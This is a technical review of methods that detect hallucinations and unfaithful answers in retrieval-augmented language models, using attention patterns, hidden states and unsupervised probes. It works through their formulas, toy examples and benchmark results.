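An answer is unfaithful if it contradicts the supplied document. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) also counts answers that go beyond the document. Suppose a document says that a museum closes on Mondays, but the museum has since changed its closing day to Tuesday. The answer "Monday" is then false, but a detector that only compares answers with the document cannot find the error, because the answer is faithful. The answer "Tuesday"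 is unfaithful even though it is true.

Most researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the document is right. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "contextual hallucination" for cases where the prompt contains the correct facts and the model still gets them wrong. An answer that contradicts an accurate document is both false and unfaithful, but an unsupported addition may still be true.

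Attention is a natural place to look for unfaithfulness because facts from the document can reach an answer token only through attention, while the feedforward networks can supply facts that the model learned in training. But an answer token can depend on the document without attending to it strongly. For example, one layer can carry a date from the document to the last token of the question, and a later layer can carry it from there to the answer.

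### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues compare the attention that a head gives to the prompt with the attention it gives to the answer so far. At each step they compute the average weight per prompt token, $\bar A_{\text{context}}$, and the average weight per answer token, $\bar A_{\text{new}}$. The lookback ratio is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar A_{\text{context}}}{\bar A_{\text{context}} + \bar A_{\text{new}}}$$

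A head that attends evenly to all tokens has a ratio of 0.5. Because the formula averages attention over tokens, the ratio can be low even when most of the attention goes to the prompt. If 100 prompt tokens receive 80% of the attention and 10 answer tokens receive 20%, the averages are 0.008 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.29. With the same split and 40 answer tokens, the ratio rises to 0.62. It therefore depends on the position in the answer as well as on the head's behaviour. *LEMON* (2026), which describes the same features in work on monitoring new models, sets the answer's average to 0 for the first answer token, so the ratio there is 1.

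Lookback Lens is a supervised probe on these ratios. It averages each head's ratio over a stretch of the answer and feeds the averages for all heads (1,024 in Llama 2-7B) to a logistic regression. For training and testing, Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2-7B write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. People also checked 70 summaries, and their judgments matched GPT-4o's 97% of the time.

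The table compares the ratios with a probe on the hidden states of layer 28. In the first two rows, the detectors classify passages that GPT-4o had already separated into supported and unsupported ones. In the last two, they classify eight-token windows, which is closer to real use because nobody has marked the errors in advance.

| Passages | Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens | Hidden-state probe |
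|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Questions | Questions / summaries | 0.912 / 0.853 | 0.914 / 0.836 |
| Marked | Summaries | Summaries / questions | 0.888 / 0.820 | 0.833 / 0.847 |
| Windows | Questions | Questions / summaries | 0.871 / 0.661 | 0.973 / 0.577 |
| Windows | Summaries | Summaries / questions | 0.853 / 0.660 | 0.952 / 0.588 |

With windows, the hidden-state probe is much better than the ratios on the task it was trained on and worse on the other task. The ratios transfer better, but their AUROC still drops by a large amount, to 0.66.

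A fixed formula, such as an average ratio over all heads, would work poorly because it would mix heads with opposite effects. The trained weights show that more attention to the prompt predicts a supported answer for some heads and an unsupported one for others. When Chuang and colleagues kept only the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign, the detector trained on questions scored 0.828 on summaries. It scored 0.754 with only the 100 most positive heads and 0.744 with only the 100 most negative. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads keep the answer consistent with itself, which requires attention to earlier answer tokens.

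### TOHA's divergence

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, measure how costly it is to connect the answer to the prompt. Their detector, TOHA, performs the following steps for one attention head:

1. Turn each attention weight $w_{ij}$ into a distance, $1 - w_{ij}$, so that strong attention means a short distance.
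2. Divide the tokens into a prompt set $P$ and an answer set $R$, and set all distances within the prompt to 0.
3. Find the cheapest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens.
4. Add up the lengths of those links and divide by the number of answer tokens.

If $F$ is the cheapest set of links, known as a minimum spanning forest, the result is

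$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in F}(1 - w_{ij})$$

It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value is supposed to indicate hallucination.

Suppose a two-token prompt is followed by a two-token answer, with the tokens numbered 1 to 4. Token 3 attends to tokens 1 to 3 with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and token 4 attends to tokens 1 to 4 with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Token 3's shortest link to the prompt is therefore to token 2, at a distance of 0.2. Token 4 is 0.8 from its nearest prompt token but only 0.4 from token 3, so it connects to the prompt through token 3. The two links add up to 0.6, and the score is 0.3.

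In a second case, the answer tokens spread their attention, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for token 3 and 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 for token 4. The shortest links are then 0.7 from token 3 to the prompt and 0.7 from token 4 to token 3, so the score rises to 0.7.

The term "topological" comes from another way to compute the same number. At a distance threshold of 0, the prompt is one cluster and each answer token is its own. As the threshold rises, clusters merge once a link between them is no longer than the threshold. In the first example, token 3 joins the prompt at 0.2 and token 4 at 0.4. Topologists draw the lifetime of each separate cluster as a bar, and the bars' lengths again add up to 0.6. TOHA uses no higher-dimensional features such as loops.

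Unlike the lookback ratio, the divergence counts only the strongest links. An answer token that gives 0.1 of its attention to each of ten words in the right sentence is at a distance of 0.9 from each word, although the sentence receives all of it. The divergence is lowest when each token concentrates on one other token, as happens when a model copies text. The links also have no direction, so an answer token can connect to the prompt through a later token, even though no information can flow along that route.

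Bazarova and colleagues interpret the sum of the links as a measure of how novel the answer is relative to the prompt. They prove that this sum is at least as large as the increase in the length of the minimum spanning tree when the answer is added to the prompt. Tree length can be used to estimate entropy. They also prove that changing every attention weight by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the score per token by at most $\varepsilon$. But a good paraphrase is also novel, so novelty does not necessarily mean that an answer is unfaithful.

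### Choosing the heads

TOHA averages the divergence over at most ten heads, chosen using labelled answers. It ranks all heads by the average divergence of hallucinated answers minus that of grounded ones. It then tries the top one, the top two and so on up to ten, and keeps the number with the highest AUROC on the same labelled answers. The experiments used 100 labelled answers, and 50 worked nearly as well.

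Bazarova and colleagues call the method training-free because it fits no weights. It is also single-pass, but it needs labels to choose which heads to use and how many, and to ensure that a high divergence indicates hallucination in each. Some of this choice carries over between datasets. In one comparison, the same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama 2-7B separated the two classes well on all three datasets.

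Many of the selected heads were copying heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. Identifying them requires no hallucination labels, so Bazarova and colleagues also tested a version that averages the four strongest copying heads.

| Model | Data | Heads chosen with labels | Four copying heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | CoQA | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2-7B | RAGTruth questions | 0.65 | 0.62 |
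| Mistral-7B | CoQA | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | RAGTruth questions | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The version without labels does almost as well as the labeled version with Llama but scores 0.10 to 0.12 lower with Mistral. It is training-free, but the idea of using copying heads came from inspecting heads selected using labels in the same two models. A test on other models would be more convincing.

### TOHA's results and cost

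The main experiments cover five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the AUROC of TOHA followed by that of SelfCheckGPT with 20 extra answers.

| Model | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.67 |
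| Llama 2-13B | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | – | – | 0.84 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.72 |

TOHA does better in 13 of the 21 comparisons and ties in one, and it requires far less computation. The Attention Score from *LLM-Check*, which does not take into account where the prompt ends, ranged from 0.44 to 0.61 on the same data.

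The high values are all on CoQA and SQuAD, where Bazarova and colleagues' labelling probably contributes to them. They counted an answer as grounded if it matched a reference answer exactly, and as hallucinated if it had little overlap with the references, contained none of them and failed a check by GPT-4o. They excluded answers that met neither definition. SQuAD's reference answers are phrases taken from the passage, so its grounded answers are mostly copies, which suits a detector built on copying heads.

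On RAGTruth, where people marked the errors in longer answers, TOHA's advantage is much smaller. A baseline that uses the entropy of the token probabilities scored between 0.53 and 0.68. TOHA beat it in three of six cases, tied in two and lost in one. Bazarova and colleagues point out that unsupported tokens are a small part of a long answer. In a 100-token summary, changing the length of one link can change the average by at most 0.01, so a single wrong number may have almost no effect.

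With the same head selection, the divergence scored 0.90 and the lookback ratio 0.76 on CoQA with Llama 2-7B. On XSum with Qwen2.5-7B, they scored 0.69 and 0.58. The divergence led by 0.08 and 0.09 on two other combinations of dataset and model. These results are good evidence that the divergence is the better score when only a few heads are available, but they do not show that TOHA beats Lookback Lens, which learns a positive or negative weight for every head. A classifier trained on the divergences of all heads beat TOHA by 0.06 to 0.10 on CoQA and the RAGTruth questions.

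In a timing test on 16 examples, TOHA was about seven times as fast as SelfCheckGPT with one extra answer. Bazarova and colleagues extrapolate that it would be more than 70 times as fast with the usual 10 to 20 answers. This speed depends on choosing the heads beforehand, because computing the divergence for every head takes a lot of computation.

### Attention and feedforward contributions

An answer can also depart from a document because the model's own knowledge overrides it. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines a score for how much the model uses the document with a score for the influence of its feedforward networks.

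The external context score, $E$, uses attention only to select tokens. For each answer token and each head, it takes the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention and averages their last-layer hidden states. The score is the cosine similarity between that average and the answer token's last-layer hidden state. A low value can mean that the head attended to the wrong tokens, or that it attended to the right ones but their information did not reach the output.

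The parametric knowledge score, $P$, measures how much a feedforward network changes the model's prediction of the next token. The model's output layer converts the hidden states before and after the network into next-token probabilities, and $P$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical. Sun and colleagues take a large change to mean that the network added stored knowledge, although it might also change the prediction for other reasons, such as grammar.

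For each token, ReDeEP subtracts one score from the other:

$$\mathcal{H} = \alpha\sum_{\text{layers}} P - \beta\sum_{\text{heads}} E$$

It then averages $\mathcal{H}$ over the answer. It uses the heads whose weight matrices indicate the most copying behaviour, and finding them takes no labels. But Sun and colleagues use labelled validation data to choose the number of heads, the number of layers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These choices vary a lot. For example, on RAGTruth, the token-level version uses one head and 10 layers for Llama 2-7B, and three heads and 30 layers for Llama 3-8B.

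| Model, on RAGTruth | Context score only | Parametric score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.723 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.804 | 0.721 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.734 | 0.610 | 0.752 |

In this version, the feedforward networks add only 0.01 to 0.02 to the context score. They add 0.04 to 0.10 in a second version, which compares whole chunks of text and computes their similarity with a separate embedding model. That version reached 0.746, 0.824 and 0.729. In the TOHA paper's comparison of the two detectors on all of RAGTruth, TOHA scored slightly higher, 0.70 to 0.68 with Llama 2-7B and 0.80 to 0.77 with the 13B model.

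Later detectors build on ReDeEP. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) adds semantic entropy. *InterpDetect* uses a small substitute model, Qwen3-0.6B, to compute similar context and parametric scores, then trains classifiers on those scores to check financial answers, including answers from GPT-4.1-mini.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that contain facts from a knowledge graph, such as a film and its release year. Its attention feature is the share of attention on the shortest path of facts from the question to the answer, minus the share on everything else. A second feature, semantic alignment, compares the answer's hidden states with those of the retrieved facts. The detector, GGA, uses boosted decision trees trained on about 30,000 labelled answers. Finding the shortest path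 requires knowing the correct answer, so the attention feature is not available in ordinary use.

The attention feature alone had an AUROC of 0.55 with Llama 2-7B and 0.51 with Qwen2.5-7B. Adding alignment raised these to 0.66 and 0.67. Most of the final 0.83 and 0.85 came from surface features such as the answer's length and number of commas.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, replace attention with layer-wise relevance propagation because they argue that attention-based attributions do not faithfully explain a model's predictions. Their method starts from the score of an output token and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer so that the total stays the same. The results form a graph of which passages contributed to which parts of the answer, and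 a small language model fine-tuned on labelled answers classifies each part.

| Method | What it measures | Use of correctness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Attention | Trains a logistic regression |
| TOHA | Attention | Chooses up to ten heads |
| TOHA with copying heads | Attention | None in the score |
| ReDeEP | Attention, hidden states, feedforward changes | Chooses heads, layers and weights |
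| *InterpDetect* | Scores like ReDeEP's, from a small model | Trains classifiers |
| GGA | Attention, hidden states, surface features | Trains decision trees |
| Reasoning graph | Relevance propagation | Fine-tunes a language model |

### Attending to a passage and misstating it

All the attention features are based on the assumption that a model attending to the document also uses it. Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 2-7B's hallucinated answers from RAGTruth. They split each document into passages, found the one that received the most attention while the model wrote the unsupported words, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage revealed the conflict. It did in 77.5% of cases, so the model was usually attending to the right place when it made the error.

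The test shows that a detector cannot rely on the amount of attention alone, but it does not show that attention is uninformative, because there is no matching figure for correct answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model loses the information after attending to it, perhaps because other heads suppress what the copying heads retrieve. The external context score therefore compares hidden states instead of adding up attention weights.

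That score was higher for truthful answers in 1,006 of Llama 2-7B's 1,024 heads, whereas Chuang and colleagues found mixed signs for attention alone. This consistency across heads suggests that the score depends less on where a particular head attends than on the general similarity between the answer's final states and the document's.

Sun and colleagues also replaced the attention of copying heads with random noise. This made truthful answers less likely, and had a larger effect than the same change to other heads in the same layers. The copying heads therefore help the model produce faithful answers. It is harder to establish this way whether ordinary hallucinations come from a failure of the same heads, since random noise is a much cruder disturbance.

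In the knowledge-graph study, more attention to the path containing the right facts was associated with slightly more hallucination on average, but the direction of the association depended on alignment. When alignment was low, 22.2% of answers with little attention to the path were hallucinated, compared with 10.9% of those with much attention. When alignment was high, the rates were 5.0% with little attention and 9.5% with much. Li, Han and colleagues interpret heavy attention to the path as over-reliance on a shortcut. But the path contains the answer to these one-step questions, so it is unclear why attending to it would be a mistake.

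Attention sinks cause a different problem. The lookback ratio and TOHA's divergence both count attention to the opening marker as attention to the prompt, because the marker is part of the prompt. If token 1 in the four-token example is the opening marker and both answer tokens put 0.9 of their attention on it, the divergence falls to 0.1. This is lower than for the answer that drew on token 2, even though the marker carries none of the document's content.

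Bazarova and colleagues found that, in the heads TOHA selects, hallucinated answers often attend strongly to the first token, and grounded answers do so less. Copying heads are known to fall back on the first token when they find nothing to copy, so this attention sink can indicate missing support. A stronger sink by itself lowers the divergence, yet TOHA selects heads in which hallucinated answers have a higher divergence. Hallucinated answers can have both a stronger sink and a higher divergence if grounded answers concentrate even more on the tokens they copy. Classifiers trained only on attention to the first token reached 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.75 to 0.98 for classifiers trained on the divergence, so the sink accounts for only part of the signal.

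Even an answer that stays close to the document can be unfaithful. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) links answer sentences to retrieved passages by embedding similarity rather than attention. On RAGTruth questions, grounded answers from the three Llama 2 models were slightly better connected to the passages than hallucinated ones, but for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B the hallucinated answers were better connected. One unfaithful GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, closely followed the wording of the passages and received the highest possible score. The differences were small, and only 4.4% of GPT-4's answers were hallucinated, so the reversal for that model rests on few examples. If stronger models tend to make errors that stay close to the source, detectors tuned on Llama 2's errors may miss them.

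## Finding a hallucination subspace in unlabelled answers

A language model in everyday use writes many answers, some of them false, with no labels to show which. The fixed formulas described so far score each question or text on its own. HaloScope, by Du and colleagues, instead pools hundreds or thousands of unlabelled answers and looks for directions along which the false ones stand out.

Du and colleagues describe the stream as a mixture of two distributions:

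$$P_{\text{unlabelled}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{true}} + \pi\,P_{\text{hal}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of false answers, which they expect to be small to moderate.

### HaloScope step by step

1. Place each question in front of the model's answer, run the model over both, and keep the last token's hidden state at one layer. This gives one vector $f_i$ per answer.
2. Subtract the average of all the vectors from each one.
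3. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix $F$ and compute its singular value decomposition, $F = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the answers vary along them.
4. Score each answer by its squared projections on the first $k$ directions, weighted by the singular values $\sigma_j$:

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,\langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2$$

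5. Guess that an answer is false if its score exceeds a threshold $T$, and true otherwise.
6. Train a small neural network on the vectors and the guessed labels.

Only the network from the last step evaluates new answers, so they need no further samples. The layer, $k$ and $T$ are chosen using the labelled validation set.

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates and the pool held six answers. Their average is (4, 2).

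| Answer | Position | After centring | Squared projection on $v_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true | (3, 2) | (−1, 0) | 0.94 |
| B, true | (5, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.94 |
| C, true | (4, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.06 |
| D, true | (4, 3) | (0, 1) | 0.06 |
| E, false | (8, 3) | (4, 1) | 17 |
| F, false | (0, 1) | (−4, −1) | 17 |

The answers vary most along the line through E and F, so $v_1$ is (4, 1) divided by its length, $\sqrt{17}$. Its singular value, 6, scales every score equally when $k = 1$. E and F lie on opposite sides of the average, but squaring the projection gives them the same high score. Any threshold between the scores of B and E labels all six answers correctly.

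### When the largest differences are not about truth

A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which answers differ most, without using any information about whether they are true. HaloScope therefore works only if these directions separate true answers from false ones. In their conference slides, Du and colleagues give a geometric argument that they should, because if true answers lie close to the average, the direction of greatest variance has to point towards the false ones.

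*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used the same idea to find unfamiliar inputs in an unlabelled mixture. Its method measures deviations from a set of examples known to be normal, and the paper proves that unfamiliar examples have larger projections on average. HaloScope has no set of answers known to be true, so it measures deviations from the average of the mixture itself. It also has no comparable proof.

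True answers to different questions can also be far apart, because they concern different things. Suppose the horizontal coordinate depends on topic and the vertical one on truth, and the centred vectors are:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | (−2, 1), twice | (−2, −1), twice |
| Medicine | (4, 1) | (4, −1) |

The leading direction is now horizontal. The squared projection is 4 for every geography answer and 16 for both medical answers. With a threshold between these values, HaloScope labels the medical answers false and the geography answers true, which is right for three of the six. A supervised probe could separate the true answers from the false ones perfectly by their vertical coordinate. Adding the vertical direction to HaloScope's score does not help, because the vertical coordinates are 1 and −1, which have the same square.

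Answer length or style could have the same effect as topic, for example if a few long answers are mixed with many short ones. The classifier in the last step can average out random mistakes in the guessed labels, but not mistakes that correlate with topic, because it can learn to recognise the topic.

### The share of false answers

The vertical direction failed in that example because half of the answers were false. Suppose more generally that a share $\pi$ of the answers is false, and that all true answers sit at one point and all false ones at another, a distance $d$ away. The average then lies $\pi d$ from the true answers and $(1-\pi)d$ from the false ones. The table gives the squared projections onto the line between the two points, and the variance along it, in units of $d^2$.

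| Share false | True answers | False answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

When 10% of the answers are false, the false answers score 81 times as high as the true ones. At 50% the scores are equal, and above that the true answers score higher, so the guessed labels are reversed. When very few answers are false, they still stand out along this direction, but they add so little variance that topic or length can easily determine the leading directions instead. HaloScope would therefore have difficulty with a model that is rarely wrong.

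When more than 50% of the answers are false, the reversal happens only if the false answers lie mostly on one side of the true ones. If they scatter in all directions, as E and F do, the average stays among the true answers whatever the share of false ones. In a test by Du and colleagues, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.794 with Llama 2-7B on Manakul and colleagues' hand-labelled sentences, 73% of which are inaccurate. If the true and false sentences had formed two compact clusters, the method would have reversed the labels. Either the false sentences were scattered, or tuning on labelled validation data avoided the settings in which the reversal occurs.

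Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured the spread of true and false answers by computing a separate covariance matrix for each. The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B on TyDiQA-GP, a set of questions with passages. In the middle layers, 64 of the 3,584 directions accounted for about 65% of the variance among true answers but only 52% to 56% among false ones. The false answers' effective rank was 1.5 to 1.6 times as high, even when each was paired with a true answer to the same question. This is consistent with false answers being scattered. HaloScope relies on a handful of directions capturing the false answers, which these results make less likely.

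### HaloScope's original results

Du and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama 2-Chat and OPT on four question sets. They counted an answer as true if its BLEURT score, a trained measure of similarity in meaning to the reference answer, was above 0.5. They kept a quarter of the questions for testing and took the unlabelled answers from most of the rest. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 2-7B-Chat.

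| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions (approximate) | 200 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.557 | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.444 |
| EigenScore | 0.519 | 0.740 | 0.717 | 0.464 |
| CCS, trained on model answers | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
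| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |

HaloScope has the highest AUROC in every column. It leads the next-best method by 0.107 on TruthfulQA and 0.137 on TyDiQA-GP, but by only 0.014 and 0.017 on the two largest test sets. The next-best method on those two sets is lexical similarity, which needs ten sampled answers to each question. With OPT-6.7B, HaloScope also led on all four sets, by 0.009 to 0.093. The larger models gave higher AUROCs, including 0.824 for OPT-13B on TruthfulQA.

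A classifier trained on the same TruthfulQA answers with their true labels scored 0.810, which Du and colleagues treat as an upper bound that HaloScope's 0.786 nearly matches. The classifier learned from only 512 answers, so more labels would probably raise that bound. With about 200 test questions, each score also has a standard error of roughly 0.03.

Small changes to the experiment moved HaloScope's TruthfulQA result by similar amounts. A different random split gave an AUROC of 0.764, and sampling the unlabelled answers instead of taking the most likely ones gave 0.766. The AUROC was 0.755 with 500 unlabelled answers and 0.786 with 512. Twelve more answers are unlikely to have improved the method that much, so most of the difference is probably noise. With only 100 unlabelled answers, the AUROC was still 0.733.

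Relabelling the TruthfulQA answers by ROUGE-L overlap lowered HaloScope's score to 0.742 and raised the lexical similarity score to 0.678, which cut HaloScope's lead from 0.107 to 0.064.

### Subspace size, layer and transfer

Du and colleagues varied the number of directions $k$ from 1 to 10 on TruthfulQA and found that a moderate number worked best. Dropping the singular values from the score lowered the AUROC by 0.008 to 0.038 across two models and two datasets. Performance rose with depth until about layers 8 to 14 of Llama's 32 and then declined. Summing the scores of all layers gave an AUROC of 0.658 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.786 for the best single layer.

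On all four datasets, the trained classifier did better than the projection score alone. When the guessed labels came from semantic entropy instead of the projection score, the classifier reached only 0.660 on TruthfulQA, so the method's performance depends on the subspace as well as the extra training.

Du and colleagues tested transfer by using the directions from one dataset to label answers from another. With directions from TriviaQA, HaloScope scored 0.763 on TruthfulQA, close to the 0.786 it reached with TruthfulQA's own. The leading directions therefore aren't specific to one set of questions. However, HaloScope still trained its classifier on TruthfulQA answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained detector would work on new kinds of question. Du and colleagues list large differences between the unlabelled and test answers as a limitation.

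Each question in these tests has one answer. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising hard questions, which models often answer wrongly, even if it could not tell a false answer from a true one to the same question.

### Consistency between a statement and its negation

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) control for topic with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts share nearly all their words, but one is true and the other false.

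CCS records the last token's hidden state for each text. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, so that the final word itself no longer separates them. A linear probe then maps each state to a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average of

$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

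The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises such outputs. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so it cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

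Averaged over five models and ten datasets with balanced labels, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one test, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered UnifiedQA's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS can thus pick up information that the model's output does not reflect.

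The consistency requirement seems to contribute little to these results. When Burns and colleagues used no loss function and instead split the pairs along the first principal component of the differences between their two states, they still reached 70.1%. Like HaloScope, this method relies on the leading direction of variation, but its pairs are built so that truth should be the main remaining difference.

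*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can minimise the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, consider a probe that gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ if the property holds, and the reverse if it does not. Its loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and a linear probe may not be able to represent them all.

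Their experiments showed that the problem also arises in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The principal-component method and k-means clustering separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS for many random starting points. When they used a more natural addition, "Alice thinks it is positive", the methods similarly learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

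Subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair, and the next most prominent difference may be something other than truth. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran less artificial tests on Llama 3.1. On statements by politicians and other public statements, labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning, the predictions of CCS and nearly all the other methods agreed more with political leaning than with accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. CCS also became much worse at judging mathematics solutions when all its training examples were correct but, to the researchers'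 surprise, not when they were all wrong. On computer commands, when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones.

These tests did not include HaloScope, but it has less protection against such features than CCS because it does not compare matched pairs. Canavan and colleagues also point out that such failures can go unnoticed, because the people who most need a method without labels have no labels to check it against.

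Truth also has to be prominent in the model's representations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a method that searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. In an extreme case, the paper defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without giving the model this definition, and the method did no better than guessing.

### Labels from Wikipedia

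*Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MIND, a method that gets its labels from existing text. MIND cuts a Wikipedia article just before a randomly chosen name or other entity, has the model continue, and keeps the first sentence of the continuation. It labels the sentence sound if it begins with the original entity, and a hallucination if the entity does not appear at all. A small neural network then learns to predict these labels from the last token's final-layer hidden state.

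This needs no human annotation, but the labels still come from an outside reference, and they can be wrong. If the article says that someone was born in Chicago, MIND counts "Illinois" as a hallucination even though it is true, and it counts a sentence as sound if the model writes "Chicago" but then gets the year wrong. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) describes a statement that MIND wrongly flags, and instead derives labels from the model's uncertainty while it reasons about a statement, though these labels will be wrong wherever the model is confidently mistaken.

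Su and colleagues tested MIND on sentences that six models had generated and two people had checked. Their reported "AUC" values do not behave like AUROCs. With Llama 2-13B-Chat, the supervised probe SAPLMA has a correlation of zero with the human labels but an AUC of 0.30, where an AUROC would be near 0.5. The correlations are therefore easier to interpret, and they ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 for MIND, from 0.31 to 0.41 for SelfCheckGPT with an inference model, and from −0.14 to 0.05 for SAPLMA. MIND took 0.05 seconds per answer and SelfCheckGPT took about 15 seconds.

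Su and colleagues suspect that SAPLMA failed because it was trained on statements that the tested models did not write. A further experiment supports this explanation. For Llama 2-7B-Chat, MIND's correlation was 0.49 when it was trained on that model's own continuations and 0.24 when it was trained on OPT's. MIND therefore needs new training data for each model, though the data can be generated automatically.

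### Unlabelled compression with a labelled classifier

LOTUS, which Sharma and colleagues published in October 2026, uses unlabelled answers only to compress the hidden states. A classifier trained with labels separates true answers from false ones.

For each answer, LOTUS takes nine middle layers and summarises every hidden-state coordinate over the answer's tokens. One summary holds the maximum, another the 5th and 95th percentiles, and a third the same percentiles of the change from one layer to the next. Each summary is a matrix $X$ with a row per layer and a column per feature. A Tucker-2 decomposition then finds two sets of perpendicular directions, $U_L$ for layers and $U_F$ for features, that preserve as much as possible of the summaries' total squared size:

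$$G = U_L^\top X\,U_F$$

LOTUS feeds the 896 numbers in the small matrices $G$ from the three summaries to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Like HaloScope, LOTUS keeps the directions of largest variation, but its classifier learns from labels how to use each number instead of assuming that a large projection means a false answer.

LOTUS reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.92 with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four question sets. The best of the tested methods that use no labelled training answers, which included HaloScope, scored between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the model and dataset.

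Sharma and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, so they could also check whether LOTUS only detects hard questions. They put all the answers to a question in either the training data or the test data. When they split the answers at random instead, over 90% of the questions appeared in both, and LOTUS's AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.12. They also compared only answers to the same question, so that the question's difficulty couldn't affect the score. LOTUS still scored 0.81 to 0.88 on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, so it can distinguish between such answers.

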